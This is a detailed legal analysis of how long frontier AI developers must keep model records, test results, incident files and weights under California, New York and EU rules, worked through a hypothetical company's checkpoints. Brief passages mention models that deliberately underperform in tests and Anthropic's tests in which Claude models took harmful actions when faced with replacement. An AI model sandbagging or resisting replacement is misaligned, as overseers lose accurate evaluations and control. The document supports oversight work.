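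The clause doesn't cover the internal-use summaries either, because the company sends them to OES and DIGIT and doesn't publish them. This is even clearer in New York, where the clause covers documents published to comply with section 1421 and the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The company could therefore delete its copy of a summary, and the assessment behind it, the day after filing. That would be unwise, because it might later need the assessment to show that it wrote the summary in good faith.

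#### When the five years begin

Neither text gives a starting event. Suppose the company's lawyers redact the framework on 20 December 2026, the company publishes it on 4 January 2027, and a new version replaces it on 4 January 2028. The five years could end on any of three dates:

- 20 December 2031, counting from the redaction
- 4 January 2032, counting from publication
- 4 January 2033, counting from the day the redacted version came down.

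The five years seem to start at publication, because the New York State Senate's text and California's both introduce the subject with the words "When a frontier developer publishes documents". If the company repeats the same redacted paragraph in each year's framework, each publication would start another five years. Counting from the day the company takes a version down is safer, and storing a few pages for another year costs almost nothing.

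DIGIT could settle the question for New York by regulation. OES has no such general power, so a court would probably have to settle it for California.

#### New York's disclosure statement

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, but doesn't specify how long they must keep old ones. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list its current owners and everyone who owned 5% or more of it in the preceding five years, which in effect requires it to keep five years of ownership records. The developer must also renew the statement early if ownership of the model changes or if other information in the statement changes materially.

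### Ten years for technical documentation in the EU

Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. A signatory must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The company releases R2 on 1 September 2027, so it must keep R2's documentation until at least 1 September 2037.

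The retention period for the Model Documentation Form ends on the same date. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a signatory updates the form when the information changes and keeps previous versions until ten years after the model is placed on the market. The period doesn't restart with each update. If the company replaces version 1 of the form in 2028 and version 2 in 2036, it may discard both on 1 September 2037, even though version 2 will have been out of date for only a year or so. Measure 1.3 also requires the company to protect the information from unintended alterations, so it should consider storing old versions as read-only files.

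An earlier draft would have made signatories keep old versions for longer. The transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver and Bommasani, counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market. If the company sold R2 until September 2031, the draft would have required it to keep the old forms until September 2041. The final text makes the end date easier to calculate, since a company knows it on the day of release, but gives less time to investigate harm that appears late in a model's commercial life.

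#### Gaps in Measure 10.1

The measure requires a description of the evaluations, including the results, so a signatory could comply by keeping the scores and methods for ten years and deleting the transcripts after a month. But the AI Office can ask for further random samples from an evaluation, which the signatory could not supply if it had deleted the transcripts.

Unlike Measure 1.1, Measure 10.1 doesn't mention previous versions. If the company replaced R1's test results with R2's in its description, it might argue that it had kept the documentation because an up-to-date document still existed. The better reading is that "retained" also covers the old text, because otherwise the AI Office couldn't check what the company knew when it let staff use R1.

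The measure also requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, such as the February decision to start using R1. That duty comes in a separate paragraph after the ten-year rule, so it is unclear whether the ten years apply to it, though a cautious company would assume they do.

#### Companies that haven't signed

The binding law also has a ten-year rule, though a narrow one. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the EU market. The representative must be able to keep a copy of the Annex XI technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after that placement. The rule applies to Meta as well as to signatories such as OpenAI. For models with systemic risk, the documentation includes evaluation results, so those should be kept too.

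Providers based in the EU don't need a representative. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires them to keep their documentation up to date but sets no retention period. Article 18 requires providers themselves to keep documentation for ten years, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and won't apply before December 2027.

### When R1's ten years begin

The company never sells R1, so the retention period for R1's documentation has no starting date of its own. It does have one if R1 is a version of the same model as R2. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as versions of the same model, so the company would also have to keep R1's documentation until 1 September 2037.

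The same view could make the retention period too short for later releases. A company places each model on the market only once. If the company trains R3 from R2 and releases it on 1 September 2029, R3 is still the same model, and its ten years arguably began in 2027. The company would then need to keep R3's documentation for only eight years after R3's release. It should instead count from the later date and keep the file until 1 September 2039, which the Code's "at least" allows.

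The dispute over internal use could also change the date. If staff use of R1 counts as placing the model on the market, the ten years begin on 1 March 2027 and end on 1 March 2037. This broader reading brings R1 under the EU rules earlier, so it would let the company discard R2's file six months sooner.

If the company never released R2 either, nothing would start the ten-year period under the narrow reading. That could mean the company may delete R1's file at any time, or that it must keep the file indefinitely. The Code's rule of interpretation favours keeping it, but a duty with no end date isn't workable for long. The company could sensibly count the ten years from the last day anyone used R1. If staff stopped using R1 on 31 December 2028, the company would keep the file until 31 December 2038.

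New York's repealed rule worked somewhat like this. It required developers to keep their test records and safety protocol for as long as the model "is deployed plus five years", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the old text. Ordinary use by staff counted as deployment, so the company would have had to keep R1's test records until 31 December 2033. H's records would have had no end date, because only testers used H and the company never deployed it. For a model on sale, the old rule would have required developers to keep records longer than the Code's ten years only if they kept the model deployed for more than five years.

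### Five years for incident files

Under Measure 9.4 of the Code, a signatory must keep each document about a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. Neither date depends on a release, so the rule also works for models used only inside the company.

Suppose someone copies H's weights from the locked server in London on 15 May 2027, and the security team writes up the theft on 20 May. The company must keep that write-up until at least 20 May 2032. An access log from April also relates to the theft, but because it predates the incident, its five years run from 15 May. If the company resolves the incident on 1 July and completes its final report on 30 August, it must keep the report until at least 30 August 2032. It is simpler and safer to keep the whole file until the last of these dates, since a final report is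 much harder to check once the evidence behind it has been deleted.

Some incidents last for days or weeks. Measure 9.2 requires both a start date and an end date, but Measure 9.4 refers only to "the date of the serious incident", so it is safer to count the retention period from the end date.

The five-year retention period doesn't help if the evidence is deleted before anyone notices the incident. If the company overwrites access logs after 30 days and discovers the theft on 1 July, it will already have overwritten the 15 May log in mid-June. The Code calls for processes to document relevant information in advance, but sets no minimum retention period for routine logs. Measure 9.4 is also subject to other EU law, and data-protection rules may require the company to remove personal details from a log before the log is due for deletion.

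### The retention schedule

The table assumes that P, R1, H and R2 count as one model, which the company first places on the market on 1 September 2027.

| Record | Legal basis | Starting event | Minimum period | Earliest end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text redacted from R2's transparency report | SB 53, section 22757.12(f); RAISE Act, section 1421(5) | Not stated; publication on 1 September 2027 is the likeliest | 5 years | 1 September 2032 |
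| Internal-use summaries and the assessments behind them | No express state period | None | None | None |
| Raw test transcripts | No express period | None | None | None |
| R2's Model Documentation Form, with earlier versions | Code, Transparency chapter, Measure 1.1 | Release of R2 | 10 years | 1 September 2037 |
| Descriptions of R2's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations | Code, Measure 10.1 | Release of R2 | 10 years | 1 September 2037 |
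| The same descriptions for R1 | Code, Measure 10.1 | Release of R2; none if R1 is a separate model | 10 years | 1 September 2037, or no date |
| Decision to start using R1 | Code, Measure 10.1 | Unclear | Unclear | 1 September 2037 is the cautious choice |
| EU representative's copy of the technical documentation | AI Act, Article 54 | Release of R2 | 10 years | 1 September 2037 |
| First write-up of the theft of H | Code, Measure 9.4 | Date of the document, 20 May 2027 | 5 years | 20 May 2032 |
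| Final report on the theft | Code, Measure 9.4 | Date of the document, 30 August 2027 | 5 years | 30 August 2032 |
| Old entries in the storage registry | No express period | None | None | None |
| Weights of any checkpoint | None | None | None | None |

### Keeping or deleting the weights

The company could delete R1's weights on 31 December 2028, the day its staff stop using the model, and keep the written records for almost nine more years. During that time, anyone could read that R1 solved 18 of 120 hacking tasks in February 2027, but nobody could run further tests on the model.

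Keeping a model's weights matters because testing methods improve. Measure 7.6 of the Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as a reason to update a Model Report. If researchers in 2029 found a way to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests, the company could apply it to R1 only if it still had the weights. The old transcripts would show what R1 wrote, but not the internal calculations that produced it. The company would also need the weights to trace some faults. If R2 turned out to have learned an undesirable behavior from R1's grading, the company would want to have R1 grade the same answers again.

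The company also couldn't easily recreate R1. Training it again from P would take 3 × 10^25 operations, and small differences in hardware or in the order of the calculations would probably produce slightly different weights. After deletion, the hash in the test record could still be used to identify a stolen copy that turned up later, but not to reconstruct the model.

#### Reasons to delete

Security is the best reason to delete files, because deleted files can't be stolen. A signatory must also keep protecting unreleased weights until it has securely deleted every copy. A model like H, which refuses nothing, could remain dangerous for years after the testers have finished with it.

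Storage cost is a weaker reason to delete any single checkpoint. Suppose R1's weights take up 2 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping one copy would cost $480 a year, which is trivial next to the cost of training, and keeping all 30 checkpoints saved during R1's training would cost $14,400. A developer with 10,000 checkpoints of that size would pay $4.8 million a year, so keeping everything could become expensive, especially with backups.

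Keeping a model available costs far more than storing it, because it ties up computers that could run something newer. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost of serving models to the public is roughly proportional to the number of models, but calls preserving their weights a "small and low-cost first step".

#### Anthropic's promise

In that post, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include how much it still expects to learn from research on past models, some users' attachment to particular models, tests in which Claude models took harmful actions when faced with replacement and given no other recourse, and, most speculatively, the models' possible welfare. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*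 acknowledges that researchers can no longer use a retired model for ongoing and comparative studies.

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, and to others by request through its API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Outsiders can therefore still run new tests on it. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep every retired model available in this way.

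The promise to keep weights goes well beyond the three sets of rules, and it covers models that never reach the public. If the example company made the same promise, it would have to keep R1. But "significant internal use" is about as vague as "extensively", and it probably wouldn't include H, which only testers use. It wouldn't include an intermediate checkpoint either, so if the security team had run its hacking tests on a January checkpoint, the company could delete the only weights the results applied to without breaking its promise.

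#### Choosing which checkpoints to keep

Under a better rule, the company would keep a checkpoint's weights for as long as the related documents if staff had used the checkpoint widely, if a report to a regulator relied on tests of it, or if it had been involved in an incident. The company could delete most of the other checkpoints from R1's training soon after the run ended.

Keeping an encrypted copy offline, with the key stored separately, would reduce the risk of theft. After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model, which stopped METR from running it. But someone with the key could still reopen the model for a later investigation, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had deleted it.

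H is the hardest case. The company would normally be right to delete H once testing ends and keep R1, because H is the most dangerous of the four if stolen and the company could make a close substitute from R1 with very little computing. The theft in May changes that, because deleting the company's copy would no longer keep H out of a thief's hands, and the company would need H to find out what the thief can do with it.

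## Producing records for regulators, auditors and courts

The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses. California's OES and New York's DIGIT mostly have to work with what developers send them. Officials in either state will probably need the Attorney General's help to get the evidence behind a summary. Neither state's penalty clause mentions failing to keep a record.

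### Investigative powers in California

SB 53 gives no one the power to inspect a developer's records, so OES can't compel the example company to hand over the assessment that a summary is based on. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, under the clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026).

An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have gone further by requiring developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol and give the Attorney General access to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

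The Attorney General can still use general investigative powers without first filing a lawsuit. Sections 11180 and 11181 of California's Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction, inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and send written questions. A company can object in court, but it will usually lose if the Attorney General has authority over the subject, the request is reasonably specific and the records are relevant. It is less clear whether OES, which is part of the Governor's office, could use these sections to check compliance with SB 53.

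A subpoena can cover records that no rule required the company to create, such as engineers' messages, but it can't recover anything the company has already deleted. The Attorney General also has to know what to ask for. An Attorney General who has never heard of R1 can't request its February tests, but could begin by asking in writing which models staff use.

### DIGIT and the disclosure statement

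The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that the office had hired Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit, still hiring at the time, to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws.

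Large developers use the portal to file their disclosure statements, which are due by 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's print of the amended act, a statement must contain:

- the developer's name and every name it does business under
- the addresses of its head office and its offices in New York
- its main owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must receive inquiries about the act from DIGIT and other government bodies.

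A publicly traded developer lists only owners with a stake of at least 50%, so it will often have nobody to list. None of the four items identifies a model. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will help the public check which developers acknowledge that they are covered, but P, R1, H and R2 won't appear on it.

The contact person must receive DIGIT's inquiries, but the RAISE Act doesn't require the company to answer them. Like SB 53, the act contains no express inspection power. The Department of Financial Services can issue subpoenas under the state's financial laws, but the RAISE Act is in the General Business Law, so it is unclear whether DIGIT can use that power. The Attorney General is better placed to obtain records because section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows the office to subpoena them when it investigates repeated or persistent fraud or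 illegality in business.

#### Adding requirements by regulation

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* gives examples of reporting and publication requirements that DIGIT may add, including ones that cover information gathered after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. As of early December 2026, DIGIT doesn't appear to have proposed any rules. New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for public comment, so a rule proposed in January could hardly bind the example company before staff start using R1 on 1 March.

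DIGIT may be able to learn about internal models more quickly through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office" in the form that DIGIT prescribes. DIGIT could try adding an item such as "List every frontier model that more than 100 of your staff use." A developer must renew its statement when the information in it changes materially, so the list would stay fairly current. A developer could object that the legislature listed what the statement must identify and that DIGIT can't use a form to avoid the rulemaking procedure. That objection has some merit, and a regulation would be safer.

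Other states might benefit from the information DIGIT collects. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

### The AI Office's powers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to settle informally what it needs. In a formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

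Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article lets officials search the company's offices for files.

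Both powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so the example company could dispute a request about R1 made before R2's release on 1 September 2027. After that, the AI Office can ask about R1 as part of the same model as R2. However, it couldn't evaluate R1 once the company had deleted the weights.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The Commission can impose a fine for intentionally or negligently breaching the duties in the Act, not answering an information request, answering it incompletely, or refusing access to a model. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

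Departing from the Code isn't in itself a breach of the Act, but the Commission takes commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

#### Records compiled on request

Signatories don't need to keep the decisions and measures they track under Measure 10.1 of the Code in one place, and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This is sensible, since a large company's records are spread across many systems, and copying them all into one file would be expensive and might create a security risk.

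It has a drawback, however. Suppose the AI Office asks in January 2029 how the company decided to start using R1. The head of safety's approval is in an email from February 2027, the test results are in the security team's folder, and the infrastructure team has the access logs. The engineer who remembers that an early test used a different checkpoint left in 2028. Someone then has to write an account from these sources nearly two years after the decision, already knowing how things turned out.

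The AI Office would have trouble distinguishing the parts of that account that staff wrote at the time from those they reconstructed later. It could ask for the dated originals along with the compilation. To make its account easier to check, a company should put the checkpoint's hash in the email, the test results and the logs.

Signatories may compile some records later, but they must have the descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures ready in advance.

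### When a record is missing

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the violations for which New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. California's list is the same, and neither includes failing to retain a record, even though both laws require developers to keep redacted information for five years.

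If the example company skipped its summaries for March and June 2027, it could owe up to $2 million in California, where the limit is $1 million per violation. In New York, the limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million after that, so the company could owe up to $4 million if the higher limit applies before a court has ruled on the first violation.

Earlier versions of the New York bill had much larger penalties. The State Senate's original version, from March 2025, set them at up to 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing would have risked a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation. The June version replaced the percentages with limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

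DIGIT can impose one penalty itself, after notice and a hearing. It is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. If the example company filed on 1 March 2027 instead of 1 January, it would owe $59,000.

Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so neither law sets a penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident or publish a transparency report.

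The table shows how this works for several missing records.

| Failure | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sends no internal-use summary | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No such duty |
| It deletes test transcripts that its state framework promised to keep | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible fine if this leaves an information request unanswered |
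| It deletes the same transcripts without having promised to keep them | No penalty | No penalty | Same as above |
| It deletes unredacted text within five years | Breach, but no penalty in SB 53 | Breach, but no penalty in the RAISE Act | No such duty |
| It has no technical documentation for R2 | No such duty | No such duty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Other laws might cover the situation in the fourth row. California's Attorney General could argue that destroying the unredacted text was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. New York's Attorney General could seek a court order under the Executive Law, but only if the illegal conduct was repeated or persistent. Neither would be a strong deterrent to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

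#### Whether the other duties create an incentive to keep records

If a developer promises in its framework to keep records, the framework duty gives it a strong incentive to do so. Even without such a promise, the framework must describe internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its other procedures, and it seems difficult to ensure that without writing anything down. But the company can describe a light system, such as a yearly meeting with minutes, and then it needs to keep only the minutes.

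The ban on misleading statements is less effective than it first seems. A company that tested R1 carefully has good reason to keep its test records, since they would help show its good faith.

By contrast, a company with something to hide has an incentive to keep fewer records, because the Attorney General has to show that a statement was false before the company needs any defence. Suppose the company reported that R1 had passed its tests, when it had tested the January checkpoint instead. If the test record includes a hash of the tested model, the Attorney General can prove this quickly. If the company routinely deletes test records after 60 days, the Attorney General will have to rely on what staff remember.

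Courts provide some protection against this. They can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, for example by letting a jury infer that the evidence was unfavourable. Once the engineer finds R1's logging bug on 10 May 2027, the company would risk such a penalty if it let an automatic 30-day deletion run in June. A written demand to preserve records, like the one fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI in 2026, removes most doubt about whether a company expected legal trouble. But the rule does not cover records deleted before anyone suspected a problem, which may be the most useful for explaining it.

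### Whether New York's signed act required audits

Some accounts of the RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it describe a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for example, says that large developers had to hire a third party each year, publish its report with redactions and send the report to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

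The audit clause, including the division that would receive the report, is in the New York State Senate's print 6953-A, a version of the bill that never passed. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates that print to 3 June 2025 and its replacement, 6953-B, to 9 June. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June, and the later amendment identifies 6953-B as the text it repeals. The B print has no audit clause. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, written about the bill as passed, instead lists an annual review that the developer carries out itself.

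The act's sponsors may have wanted to restore audits. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced the New York State Legislature's *S. 10373* (2026), which would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were justified, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk matched the evidence.

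The bill would require a developer to show the verifier its unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer would also have to keep the verifier's report for at least five years and let DIGIT or the Attorney General inspect it on request. The bill would add any breach of these duties to the penalty clause, so failing to keep the report would carry a fine.

### Outside auditors and evaluators

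As enacted, the RAISE Act only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that this leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer, and that DIGIT's parent department lacks the expertise to make up for it. The criticism about leaving assessment to the developer is right, and applies to California too. The lack of expertise may become less of a problem as DIGIT hires staff.

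Illinois did include audits in its frontier-AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). An audit can give a company a reason to keep records where a penalty clause doesn't, because the auditor asks for evidence at every audit, not only after something has gone wrong. If the example company had to show an auditor that it reviewed R1 before the rollout, it would want the dated approval on file. How well this works in Illinois will depend on what the auditors can see and who chooses them.

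A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require large developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit their compliance with the bill's transparency rules, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify these organisations.

#### The White House Accord

Six companies have meanwhile promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

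Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors will start work without knowing which standards to audit against. Requiring companies to identify the exact checkpoint in every test record would take little work and would close a gap in all three sets of rules. Since the Accord is voluntary, a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the White House's disapproval.

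#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

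These evaluators could find problems that a regulator reading a summary would miss. At the example company, an embedded evaluator could compare the hash in the February test record with that of the file staff load, and would notice within a day or two if they differed. An evaluator could also ask for a record and report if nobody had kept it.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work full-time inside a large bank. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because an AI company can let its agreement with an evaluator lapse, while a bank can't make its examiners leave. An evaluator also has no legal power to make a company create or keep records. OpenAI's agreed scopes could exclude the models that an outsider would most want to see.

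### Whistleblower channels

Employees may be the most likely source of information about records that are missing or wrong. The security tester who ran R1's hacking tests in January knows that the tests used an earlier checkpoint, regardless of what is in the file.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against the employee for doing so, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen says the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger the public or that it has violated the act. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

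Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The security tester qualifies, but an ordinary engineer who happens to find R1's logging bug may not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if they reported a suspected violation of the act to the state.

A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the person who reported every month and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses at least quarterly. If the tester reported the checkpoint mix-up this way, the company would have to create a dated record that its leaders knew. That record would be useful to the Attorney General, because a company whose directors had read the report couldn't easily claim that it repeated the mistake in a later summary in good faith.

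The RAISE Act has no employee protections, so workers in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects people who report dangerous or illegal conduct in any industry. In September 2026, James's office urged AI workers to use its secure whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The AI Office has had a similar tool since November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

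## Checking whether the records amount to a checkpoint registry

The records that the three sets of rules require are not a checkpoint registry. A signatory to the Code has to know most of what a registry would contain, but it can spread that information across separate documents and wait until a release to write much of it down. A developer that follows only the two state laws needs to record far less.

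### The seven fields compared

The table compares the registry's seven fields with the rules. "On request" means that the rules let a regulator ask for the information. The table leaves out subpoenas because they can only be used to get information that a company happens to have kept.

| Field | California | New York | EU, for a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Required only on release | Required only on release | Required only on release, for versions rather than checkpoints |
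| Parent and training compute | Absent | Absent | Compute on request after release; parent absent unless it was already on the market |
| Location of copies | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Users and purposes | Intended uses required only on release; users absent | Intended uses required only on release; users absent | Authorised users required; purposes required only on release |
| Tests on that exact checkpoint | Summary required only on release; checkpoint absent | Summary required only on release; checkpoint absent | Results on request, and required on release; checkpoint absent |
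| Safeguards | Summary required only on release | Summary required only on release | On request, and required on release |
| Date of retirement or deletion | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The location of copies is the only field that any of the rules fully require before a release, and only signatories have to record it. The list of authorised users comes close to being fully required, but it may cover only people who can access the weights themselves.

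Even the states' entries for identity credit them with more than their laws expressly require. The New York Legislature enacted a list of contents for transparency reports that includes a model's release date and supported languages but not its name, though a report could hardly avoid naming the model. The internal-use summaries don't improve any state entry, because they need not identify a model, a test or a safeguard.

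In the EU, the company's notification about P includes an estimate of the computing used for P. The documentation form covers the released model, so it would give R2's total but not R1's.

### What an official could establish about each model

Suppose one official could read every record the rules require the example company to have made by a given date, including those it doesn't have to send to anyone. Suppose also that the company does only the minimum, labels weights by name rather than by hash, and has had no incidents, and that internal use doesn't count as placing a model on the market.

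The official can trace P fairly easily on 1 June 2027. The notification shows that it exists and took about 9 × 10^25 operations, and the storage registry shows copies in Oregon and Nevada. No state record mentions it. By 1 October the Model Report adds an account of how the company developed the model, which should cover the long training run that produced P. If the report doesn't list P among the versions in use, the official can infer that nobody runs it for ordinary work.

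By 1 June, staff have used R1 for three months. The official can find copies of it in three places and read that it solved 18 of 120 hacking tasks in February. There should also be some record of the decision to start using it, perhaps in an email. With some effort, the official could also work out a minimum for R1's total training compute. This company's Framework calls for an evaluation after every 10^25 operations of training beyond P, so three sets of results imply a total of at least 1.2 × 10^26. If the company had tied its evaluations to dates instead, the official could not infer this from the number of results. The summary that each state received on 31 March may contain only a statement that the risk from internal use is low.

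In June, the official still can't tell what the engineers use R1 for, or whether they are running the same weights that the security team tested. The official can learn what R1 is used for from the Model Report by 1 October, though the report doesn't have to give the date when staff started using it or the number of users.

H stands out in June because the test record shows a version that refuses nothing and solves 55% of the tasks. The storage registry lists it in a California office and in London. No record shows that the company made H from R1, unless the testers noted it. By October the Model Report should explain how H's risks differ from those of the other versions.

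On 1 June R2 is still in training, and the storage registry is the only record certain to list it. The Framework's estimate of when the company will reach its next risk tier may indicate that a stronger model is coming. On 1 October R2 is the best documented of the four, with a release date, a computing total, test results and a transparency report in both states. But if the company replaced the weights behind R2's web address on 20 September and judged the change immaterial, all these records would stay the same.

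No real official would see all of this. The three offices would hold much less:

| Office | 1 June 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OES | Published framework; one internal-use summary | Also two more summaries and R2's transparency report |
| DIGIT | The same, plus the disclosure statement | Also two more summaries and R2's transparency report |
| AI Office | Notification about P; EU Framework | Also the Model Report covering R1, H and R2 |

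On 1 June, none of the three offices would necessarily know about R1. If internal use did count as placing on the market, however, the AI Office would have received a Model Report on R1 by 22 March at the latest, and it would know much the same about R1 and H in June as in October.

### Whether a signatory needs a registry in order to comply

There is a good argument that a signatory can't follow the Code without something close to a registry. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires it to describe its versions and how their risks differ, compare test scores across them, and account for every stored copy of unreleased weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. Two less obvious duties point the same way:

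- Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give outside evaluators access to its most capable version on the market and to the counterpart with the fewest safeguards. It has to know which versions those are.
- Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on staff and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. The company therefore has to know who they are.

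A company that had lost track of its checkpoints could not meet most of these duties. On this view, the registry exists in substance and only the single list is missing.

The Code doesn't require a label showing that different records refer to the same file. Suppose the official asks on 1 June whether anyone has tested the weights that engineers in Manhattan are using. The test record lists "R1, final", the storage registry shows "R1" on a server in Virginia, and the access list shows that several hundred people have permission to use "coding assistant". Someone at the company may know that these three names refer to one file, but the records don't show it. If the company retrained R1 slightly in April and kept the name, all three records would still look right, but the obvious answer, that the weights had been tested, would be wrong.

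The Code also allows the records to stay in separate documents, since a Model Report may refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them. Much of the information is due only at release.

A company may also fail to know what it has a duty to know. OpenAI had signed the Code, but when it shut down its research model's family after the July 2026 break-in, it missed a checkpoint that was still running.

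The case against better describes what the rules require. The first argument still matters because a signatory could build a registry without collecting much new information, mostly by putting the same label on records it already keeps. Both arguments have little force in California and New York, where a developer can comply without a list of versions or copies.

### The main gaps

Computing thresholds leave out some models that matter. Suppose the company trains a small model, S, to imitate R2's answers, using 8 × 10^24 operations in total, including those that generated the training data. S solves nearly as many hacking tasks as R1. That total is far below the states' threshold and slightly below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so if the company uses S only internally, it may not have to keep any record of S under any of the three sets of rules. At most, an updated report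 on R2 would mention that R2 had helped to train another model.

Duties that start at release also don't apply while a model stays inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI.

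A company can create and retire a version between reports. Kwon and Casper point out that one assessed system can fork into several variants that then develop separately. Suppose three teams each train R1 a little further in April 2027, and one uses its variant to review security code until mid-June, then stops using it. The company can treat all the variants as R1 in its 30 June summary. The September Model Report describes the versions then in use, so it omits the retired variant, even though the company still runs code that variant approved.

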